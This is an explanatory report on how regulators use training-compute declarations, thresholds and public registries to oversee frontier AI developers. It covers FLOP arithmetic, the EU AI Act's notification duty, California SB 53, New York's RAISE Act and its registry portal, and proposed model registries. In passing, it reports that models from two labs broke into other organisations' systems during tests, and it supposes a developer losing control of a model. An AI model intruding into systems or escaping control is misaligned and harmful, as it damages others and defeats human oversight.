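# Compute declarations, public registries and hardware attestation in the oversight of frontier AI

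## What is a compute declaration, and when is it complete?

A compute declaration is a report by an AI developer or data centre operator of the training runs it has made or the hardware it holds. "Compute" means computing power. Governments have begun to ask for these declarations because the most capable AI models need very large amounts of compute, and because a company can hide a new algorithm far more easily than a hall full of chips. Since the developer or operator is reporting on itself, a regulator has to check both that the declaration is true and that nothing is missing. These two checks need different evidence.

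### Why regulators look at computing power

Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model does well on a large set of examples. More computing power has fairly reliably produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. Chips improved much more slowly, and developers made up the difference by spending more and connecting more chips together.

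Chips are also physical objects, unlike data and algorithms. A chip is in one place at a time and whoever holds it can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free and nobody can recall the copies. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

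*What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a supply chain with several near-monopolies. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most complex machine in the process. Nvidia designed the chips that supply over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. The main exception is Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025 and uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Outside that chain, a regulator who wants to know how many chips exist needs to ask only a handful of companies.

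An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but the main record of how many operations a past training run used is usually the developer's own logs. Sastry and colleagues' view that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify is therefore truer of hardware than of training.

Compute is also only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms can let a smaller training run produce the same ability, and some small specialised models pose risks of their own. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend the use of compute thresholds in law but want regulators to treat them as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

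### From chips and days to operations

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers such as 1.5 or 0.02. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo and colleagues compare the amount of compute used to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Chip makers often write "FLOPS" for FLOP/s, so a "teraFLOPS" in a product sheet means a trillion operations per second.

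A cluster is any group of chips that works as a single system. The chips are usually in one data centre, but Sastry and colleagues also use the term when they are far apart, so the number of clusters can differ from the number of buildings.

To get from hardware to training compute, one multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another.

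Using the peak speed listed on a chip's product page can alone put a compute estimate off by a factor of two. For the fastest version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS in BFLOAT16, a 16-bit number format common in training. An asterisk marks this as the rate with "sparsity", a mode that doubles the speed for networks in which a regular pattern of the numbers is zero. When it announced the chip, NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary rates of 1,000 teraFLOPS without sparsity and 2,000 with it. Training ordinarily runs without sparsity, so the relevant peak is half the listed figure, 989.5 teraFLOPS, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

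Take a utilisation of 40% and a run of 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. One H100 then performs

9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which California and New York law treats a model as a frontier model, takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, takes about 3,250. Epoch AI gives the H100's release price as $34,000, so 32,500 of them would cost about $1.1 billion. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues assume, the servers alone would need a little over 40 megawatts.

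The 40% is an assumption, and any error in it carries over into the answer. The answer depends just as much on how long the chips run. The same 3,250 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP if they ran for 900 days, so a chip count limits training compute only if the period is also fixed.

Newer chips reduce the number needed. To compare chip models, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate for dense (non-sparse) 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so some 14,000 of them could replace the 32,500 H100s. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, and real performance can differ. The number format also affects how many chips are needed. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and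 Epoch AI understands that the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training. If utilisation stayed at 40%, a run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would need only about 16,000 H100s.

These quantities are modest compared with the hardware now in place. Meta's Prometheus, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI had observed by the end of May 2026, had about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million from July, and its *AI chips* page for November describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest. The table applies the formula to both legal thresholds and to Grok 4's training run, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was the largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

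| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | TPUv7s needed for 90 days | Time on 760,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 1,400 | 9 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 14,000 | 4 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 162,000 | 71,000 | 19 days |

All the entries assume 40% utilisation, which a developer may not achieve across a whole site of that size. Even at half that rate, a 10^26 run would take Prometheus little more than a week.

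### Training runs, owners and chips

A declaration can describe a training run or model, a developer and its owners, or a stock of chips. Policy proposals often fail to distinguish between these, although each gives a regulator different information.

A declaration of a training run gives the developer, the model and the approximate number of operations used, which helps the regulator decide which models need testing. A declaration about a developer and its owners helps establish who is responsible for a model. It identifies the company behind the model and, if it is detailed enough, the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it even if the shares are in another name. A declaration of chips gives their number and type, which a regulator can use to calculate what their holder could train in a given period, but not what the holder has trained.

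Information about a data centre's chips, what was trained on them and who controls the developer often comes from different parties. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle data centre and Anthropic as its user. Amazon could declare the chips there, while Anthropic knows what it trained on them. Control of Anthropic depends on shares and voting rights, so it cannot be determined from who owns or uses the data centre.

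Thresholds for training runs and for chip clusters can capture different companies. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered training runs above 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the order as also covering clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit rate. A developer with 32,500 H100s would have had only a third of the cluster threshold but could still have reached the training threshold in 90 days. A company with 150,000 chips that only ran existing models for customers would have had a cluster to report but no training run.

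A registry is an official list of developers, models, owners or chips, and may be public or open only to the regulator. Sastry and colleagues treat reporting training compute and keeping an international chip registry as separate policies.

### Correctness and completeness

A tax return can be incomplete even when every figure in it is right. If a taxpayer declares a salary and the rent from one flat but leaves out a second flat let for cash, the tax officer can compare the salary with the payslips and the rent with the lease, and find both correct. Rechecking those documents will never reveal the second flat. To find it, the officer needs a record that the taxpayer did not write, such as the land register or a statement from the tenant.

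A compute declaration is correct if every item it lists exists, falls under the reporting rule and is described accurately. It is complete if it lists every item that falls under the rule. A declaration can meet either condition without the other. For example, if an operator owns 40,000 chips and declares those plus 10,000 that do not exist, its declaration is complete but incorrect.

A verifier, the party that checks a declaration, also has to check correctness and completeness differently. The verifier can check correctness by inspecting each item the declaration lists. Hardware attestation, a statement about a device's identity and state that the device signs with a secret key held inside it, can help with this check. Evidence for completeness has to come from searching places the declaration does not mention, and finding one undeclared cluster is enough to show that the declaration is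 incomplete.

A declaration can be called complete only if a rule specifies what it must list. If the rule covers runs above 10^26 FLOP, a developer that reports all of those and none of its smaller experiments has made a complete declaration. The rule must also set a reporting period and specify whether a parent company has to include its subsidiaries' chips and the chips it rents. Otherwise, two honest companies could each omit the same rented cluster because they expect the other to report it.

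In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) build this division into their plan for checking a future treaty on large-scale AI, which they define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. The first part is to verify that declared uses of compute match the declarant's description and follow the rules. The second is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, for which they distinguish two cases that need quite different methods.

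A verifier may know about a data centre but not about everything that happened inside it. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s and one training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At 40% utilisation those chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so two-thirds of their capacity remains unexplained. The unexplained part need not be a hidden run, because chips also stand idle and, as Sastry and colleagues point out, most AI compute goes into operating finished models rather than training new ones. But the verifier can now calculate how much capacity the operator still has to account for, which is the main reason to collect declarations of chips and of runs together.

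The other case is a data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that appears on no list. Subtracting declared use from declared capacity doesn't reveal this hardware, because both figures omit it.

Current rules do little to ensure that declarations are correct or complete. Ansari compared the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to verify that the reported compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, also concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

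The importance of a gap in the list depends on its size relative to a single training run. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A worldwide chip list that covered 99% of that capacity would still miss 150,000 H100-equivalents. If one developer could bring them together, they would be enough for four runs of 10^26 FLOP every 90 days.

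## What does the law require AI developers to declare about computing power?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report their training compute to a regulator. California and New York use a compute threshold to decide which companies their laws cover, but they require safety documents from those companies rather than the compute figure. The US federal government planned to collect reports on computing clusters as well as training runs, but President Trump revoked the order behind the plan in January 2025.

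### The European duty to notify

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The capability standard rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the European Commission amends it, as Article 51 requires when necessary.

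The model's provider must notify the Commission. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 52 requires the provider to notify within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it, whichever comes first.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start the notification period before training begins. A developer has to plan a large run and reserve chips for it, so the Commission expects an estimate of training compute before the main pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. If a developer works out on 1 March that a run starting in April will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its notification is due by 15 March.

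A developer whose estimate comes to 8 × 10^24 FLOP need not notify anyone yet, but the Commission expects it to keep monitoring its use. Any further training by the same developer counts toward the same model's total. If a later round of training will bring that total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day it can foresee this.

In the notification, the European Commission asks for the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. It does not separately ask how many chips the provider used or where they are, although a provider that bases its estimate on hardware would have to explain the chip count. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers file through a secure platform called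 EU SEND. The notification goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model should not receive the classification. The provider must prove its case, and can offer benchmark results, or forecasts of those results if training is unfinished. It cannot rely on safety measures, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must keep assessing. The provider's extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, those duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

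The reporting duty does not cover some very large training runs. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows this exception by counting internal use as a release if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. It seems that a laboratory outside Europe could still train a model with well over 10^25 FLOP purely for its own research and never have to report it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such a case authoritatively.

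The FAQ sets a separate test for companies that build on another developer's model. They count as providers only if their modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. To apply the test, the company needs to know the original figure, which the first developer may have given only to the Commission.

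### Records the Commission can request

The Act also requires a written record of training compute for much smaller models. Annex XI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists what providers of general-purpose models must document, including the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose, so the record-keeping duty starts at about a hundredth of the notification threshold. Providers hand over the documentation only when the AI Office asks for it, and providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

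The AI Office could use these three figures to check whether a declaration is consistent. Suppose a provider reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days on H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run would have needed about 16,000 chips. At the power draw given by Sastry and colleagues, the servers alone would have consumed about 43 gigawatt-hours. If the provider had reported 10 gigawatt-hours, the AI Office would have good reason to ask about the difference. But Annex XI allows a provider that does not know its energy consumption to estimate it from the compute it used. The energy and compute figures will then agree even if the compute figure is wrong.

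Article 91 allows the Commission to request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In each request, the Commission must set a deadline and warn the provider of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The provider's duties start when the model meets the legal condition, so late notification or designation does not postpone them.

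The Commission's remaining powers deal mainly with the model. The European Commission's explanation of its enforcement role lists access to a model for evaluation, orders to reduce risks, fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the power to restrict a model's availability or recall it. An evaluation can show what a model can do, but it does not measure how many operations went into training it. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes inspections of company premises as a power over certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and does not list them among the powers over general-purpose models. The AI Office would mostly have to use documents supplied by the provider to check a compute figure.

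The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers that released a model before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The first information requests

Enforcement of AI Act rules began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and the AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

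The Commission sent questions about safety to some developers of what Virkkunen called the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

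Published accounts disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, gives Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Mondaq briefing gives 29 August, but Euractiv had reported the requests three days earlier, so that date cannot be right for the first of them. Virkkunen wrote about the enforcement effort on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which may explain the confusion. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but Boursorama's report of the confirmation, *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), does not give the date of the requests. 24 August fits Virkkunen's remark that the Commission had acted "this week".

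The Commission did not initially name the recipients, but a later cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

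None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions under Article 55, which covers evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. The duty to report compute is in Article 52. The AI Office may have discussed compute figures with developers in the technical dialogues it has held since 2025, which the Commission calls its first tool of choice. But in its first known formal requests, the Office did not visibly check whether developers had declared their training runs accurately or left any out.

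### Thresholds without figures in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past that threshold, but it does not have to tell the state that training has begun.

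A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release, with details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers, whose revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for internal use of models, normally every three months. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovery.

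SB 53 does not require developers to state the amount of training compute in any of these disclosures. A regulator who learns that a model is covered can infer that its developer used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations, but not how many more. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations requires the same disclosures as one trained with 5 × 10^26, roughly the figure for Grok 4. The developer's revenue affects its duties more than the size of the training run does, so the additional requirements for large developers don't apply to a well-funded start-up with little revenue, even if its training run is the biggest in the world.

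The state attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer. But if a company concludes that its model used only 9 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 does not require it to send anyone the calculation. An official who suspected a mistake would first have to learn that the model existed and then obtain the training records.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services where large frontier developers must register. As in California, the law uses compute to determine whether a company is covered but does not require the company to report its compute figure.

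### The revoked US scheme

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, would have given the federal government much more information about hardware. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to demand information from industry for national defence. Companies that used, or planned to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to report on their training activities, security measures, who held the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces), and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

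The order also applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The initial definition covered machines in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Poorly connected servers are much less useful for large training runs because the chips constantly exchange results.

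In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn the order into a regular reporting system. Each quarter, companies would have reported any covered training run or cluster acquisition under way or planned within the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from the department. The proposal raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and specified that capacity be calculated without sparsity. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

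President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. With both kinds of report, officials could have calculated how much of a company's declared capacity remained unexplained. They cannot do this with the European notification, which gives the AI Office a total for one model but does not cover what else the developer used its chips for.

| Scheme | Trigger | Information about compute | Recipient and timing |
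|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | More than 10^25 FLOP | Estimated FLOP and method | AI Office, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it |
| EU technical documentation | General-purpose model; 10^23 FLOP is a rough guide | Compute, training time and energy use | AI Office, on request |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | None required | No compute report |
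| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | None required | No compute report |
| US order and proposed rule, abandoned in 2025 | Runs above 10^26 operations; clusters of about 10^20 operations per second | Training activities, cluster locations and capacity | Commerce Department, quarterly under the proposal |

None of the three statutes in the table requires a company to declare its stock of AI chips. The nearest European duty is in the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and related measurements every year. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues assume, 500 kilowatts would supply about 400 H100s, so the rule covers quite small sites. But the reports do not include the number of AI chips, and a data centre full of ordinary servers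 can use as much electricity as one that trains models.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would give the government some of the missing information. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the Department of Energy materials such as code, training data and weights on request. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips and require exporters to report signs of diversion. As introduced, neither bill would create a general inventory of the chips held by American companies.

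### Compute thresholds as a first filter

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a regulator can use it before the model exists. Developers have to budget for chips in advance, but they can't run capability tests until they have something to test. The Commission's guidelines say that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. A high threshold also spares most companies the work. At the release price Epoch AI gives for the H100, the 3,250 chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would cost about $110 million to buy, although a developer could rent them for less.

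The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech, which passes the rough test for a general-purpose model but is too specialised to be one. Providers whose models reach the higher threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also use other criteria to designate powerful models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. These corrections bring the European threshold close to the filter that Pistillo and colleagues recommend.

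A fixed threshold also becomes easier to cross as hardware improves. Prometheus could in principle perform 10^25 FLOP in nine hours, so the EU threshold now covers training runs far smaller than the largest ones. Raising it would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but more efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, since they reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. The Commission has to weigh both trends if it changes the threshold.

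Even if the threshold were adjusted, the developer would still make the estimate, choose the approximations and compare the result with the threshold. If the result is below it, the AI Office receives no notification and has nothing to check. An honest error is enough to keep a model above the threshold from being reported. A developer that assumes 38% utilisation might expect to use 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and not notify the Office. If the chips achieve 42% over the same period, the total will be 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission expects developers to notice such changes during training, but the logs that would show them also belong to the developer.

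Fines discourage false statements but don't help officials find them. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how difficult it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. Of its 140 staff members, 40 work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). The think tank Pour Demain considered the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

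Some information can reach the AI Office without passing through the developer's management. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. An engineer who knows the true size of a training run could report that a notification is wrong or missing. But someone has to know about the run and choose to report it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that developers have declared every large run.

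## What do public registries of frontier developers and models show?

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register with the state, which must publish a list of those that have filed. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and China already requires providers of many AI services to file details with the government. These registries help officials identify and contact the company responsible for a model, but the laws behind them require little or no public information about computing power. A company missing from a list may have had nothing to register or may have failed to file.

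### New York's list of developers

The registration duty is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, and the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives its full text. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement must contain:

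- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office it has in New York;
- its major owners, under different rules for private and publicly traded companies;
- the names and contact details of three points of contact.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not require a developer's statement to name a model, give a compute figure, or list data centres or chips. The state office that receives the statements can ask for more, because under section 1428 developers must provide all the information the office requires. The act also allows the office to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, such as information about the aftermath of safety incidents and copies of developers' safety frameworks. Compute is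 not among the act's examples, but the list is not exhaustive, so the office could probably add a compute question without a new law.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or there is a material change to the information it reported. The sale of a model therefore triggers a new statement, even though the old one may not have named the model. Doubling its stock of chips or training a model ten times larger than its last does not change any of the information listed in section 1428, so a developer that does either need not update its statement until the two years are up, unless the office adds questions about chips or models.

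After notice and a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the scheme's costs. A full year without filing would bring a penalty of $365,000, less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. For failures such as not transmitting a required document, the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The daily penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty", so a company that does not register may face both. The ban on operating without a current statement could cost a large developer far more than either penalty, if the state enforces it. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the rules against unregistered companies.

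### The RAISE Portal

Large developers register through the RAISE Portal, which the state opened on 10 November 2026. Infobae names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, oversees registration. According to the National Law Review, the developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and then submits the disclosure information.

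Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported two days after the launch that the portal requires a login. People without an account cannot use it to check whether DIGIT has added questions about models or compute. Bot Mutiny also found that neither the law nor the state's announcement named any company that had registered. The duty to publish a list takes effect with the rest of section 1428 on 1 January 2027, and the law sets no deadline for the first list or for updates.

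Section 1428 also leaves unclear how much the list will contain. It requires a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, and forbids DIGIT from including their contact details. Because it excludes nothing else, DIGIT may be free to publish the rest of each statement, including addresses and owners, but a list of company names alone would also seem to satisfy the law.

Even a full list would leave out some organisations that train very large models. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not have to register. The Act also exempts academic AI research at accredited New York colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, the state's public-private computing partnership. A developer based elsewhere must register only if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in New York, although a company that sells access to its model nationwide would find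 it hard to avoid meeting that condition.

DIGIT is a new office with few staff of its own. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that Governor Hochul had just announced the office's first full-time hire, with more to follow. Specialists from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already helping to implement the Act. New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI models and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. But according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it would have difficulty finding a model that its developer has not disclosed.

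### The European list of models

Under Article 52(6) of the AI Act, the European Commission must publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The Act does not specify what each entry must contain. A list of model names would apparently be enough, so the compute estimates that providers send to the AI Office could stay confidential.

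The list would not match the set of models above 10^25 FLOP, since the Commission can designate smaller models and exempt larger ones, and models for internal research may fall outside the Act. Models can also be removed from the list, because a provider with new, detailed and objective reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

The European and New York lists would be more useful together, since one covers models and the other developers. But a mismatch between them would not establish a violation. A company with a model on the European list might be missing from New York's because the model was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but half of New York's. The company's revenue may also be too low to require registration in New York. An official would need the compute figure and the company's accounts to tell whether it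 should have filed there.

### China's filing system

Public registries of algorithms are older than the current laws on frontier AI. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) identifies a New York City scheme, created by a mayoral order in 2019, as the first significant one. The scheme covered tools that city agencies used to help make decisions with a material effect on the public. Entries gave the agency, the tool's name and purpose, and the date it came into use. The city later added details such as the type of model and its training data.

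China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021 and extended it with further rules in 2022 and 2023. As McKernon and colleagues described it in 2024, the registry covers algorithms that generate new content and those that the rules describe as having "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that they could influence what people think or help people organise. Providers must file within 10 days of publication. They submit basic information, such as their name and the field where they use the algorithm, and a report assessing their own system.

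The Chinese registry exists mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption, so coverage depends on what an algorithm does, not on how much compute was used to train it. A small text generator open to the public may need an entry, but a company training a far larger model for internal research has published nothing, so the 10-day period has not begun. The number of filings is therefore a poor guide to the number of large training runs. The registry does show that a government can require AI providers to register routinely, and it gives officials a named provider to question when a service causes trouble.

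### A fuller model registry

McKernon and colleagues propose that national governments keep a much more detailed registry of frontier models. Developers would mostly report information they already have and would not need a licence. The table lists the proposed fields and a possible use for each.

| Proposed field | Possible use for an official |
|---|---|
| Basic information about the developer | Contact the company responsible for the model |
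| Open-source status | Find out which parts of the model other people can copy |
| Model size in parameters | Check whether the compute figure is plausible |
| Compute for training, retraining and post-training | Compare the total with a legal threshold |
| Amount, type and origin of training data | Check the compute figure and look for sensitive subjects, such as biological data |
| High-level description of the architecture | Interpret the figures for size and compute |
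| General information about the hardware | Ask the chips' owner to confirm the account |
| Security standards for key components | Judge how well the developer protects the model from theft |
| Methods and results of evaluations | Find out which dangerous abilities the developer tested for |
| Description of the model's functions | Compare intended uses with actual ones |
| Monitoring after release | Find out how the developer would notice misuse |

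The basic information would include the company's legal and trading names, registration or tax number, legal structure, address and contact details. It would also include a unique name for each version of the model, its release date, and whether it is still on the market. If a version caused an accident, investigators could match it to its entry. McKernon and colleagues also suggest optional fields, including the names of senior managers, parent companies, the share of foreign ownership and major customers.

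Under the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of several conditions. The example thresholds are 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), or 10^12 active parameters, the numerical settings that a model uses at any one time. The compute threshold would fall to 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data about areas such as chemical weapons, biology or cyberattacks, or shown to make dangerous work in those areas easier. McKernon and colleagues chose the general thresholds so that no model released before January 2024 would meet them. A developer that underestimates its compute might still have to register because of the model's size or the amount of training data.

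To limit paperwork, developers could group related models into a family and describe only the most capable versions in full. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous maximum for size, data or compute by 20%. For example, if the family's largest model had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a successor that used 3.5 × 10^26 would exceed that by about 17%. If its size and data also stayed within the limit, the developer would only have to report its name. The unreported increase alone, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would be five times the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

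McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before releasing it to the public. They rejected a deadline before or during training because early figures are less reliable and many experimental models never reach the public. They accept that a model could do harm before release, for example if someone stole it or its developer lost control of it during testing, and they want governments to eventually gain insight into models under development. Until then, their registry could miss the most capable model for as long as its developer used it only internally. The New York duty can apply earlier because New York, like California, counts a company as a frontier developer from the start of training.

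The detailed entries would let an official check whether a developer's figures are consistent, for instance by estimating compute from model size and the amount of data. But, as with the energy estimates in the EU documentation, the figures would still be consistent if the developer understated data and compute by the same proportion. The hardware field is more helpful because developers often rent their chips, so the official could also ask the company that rents them out.

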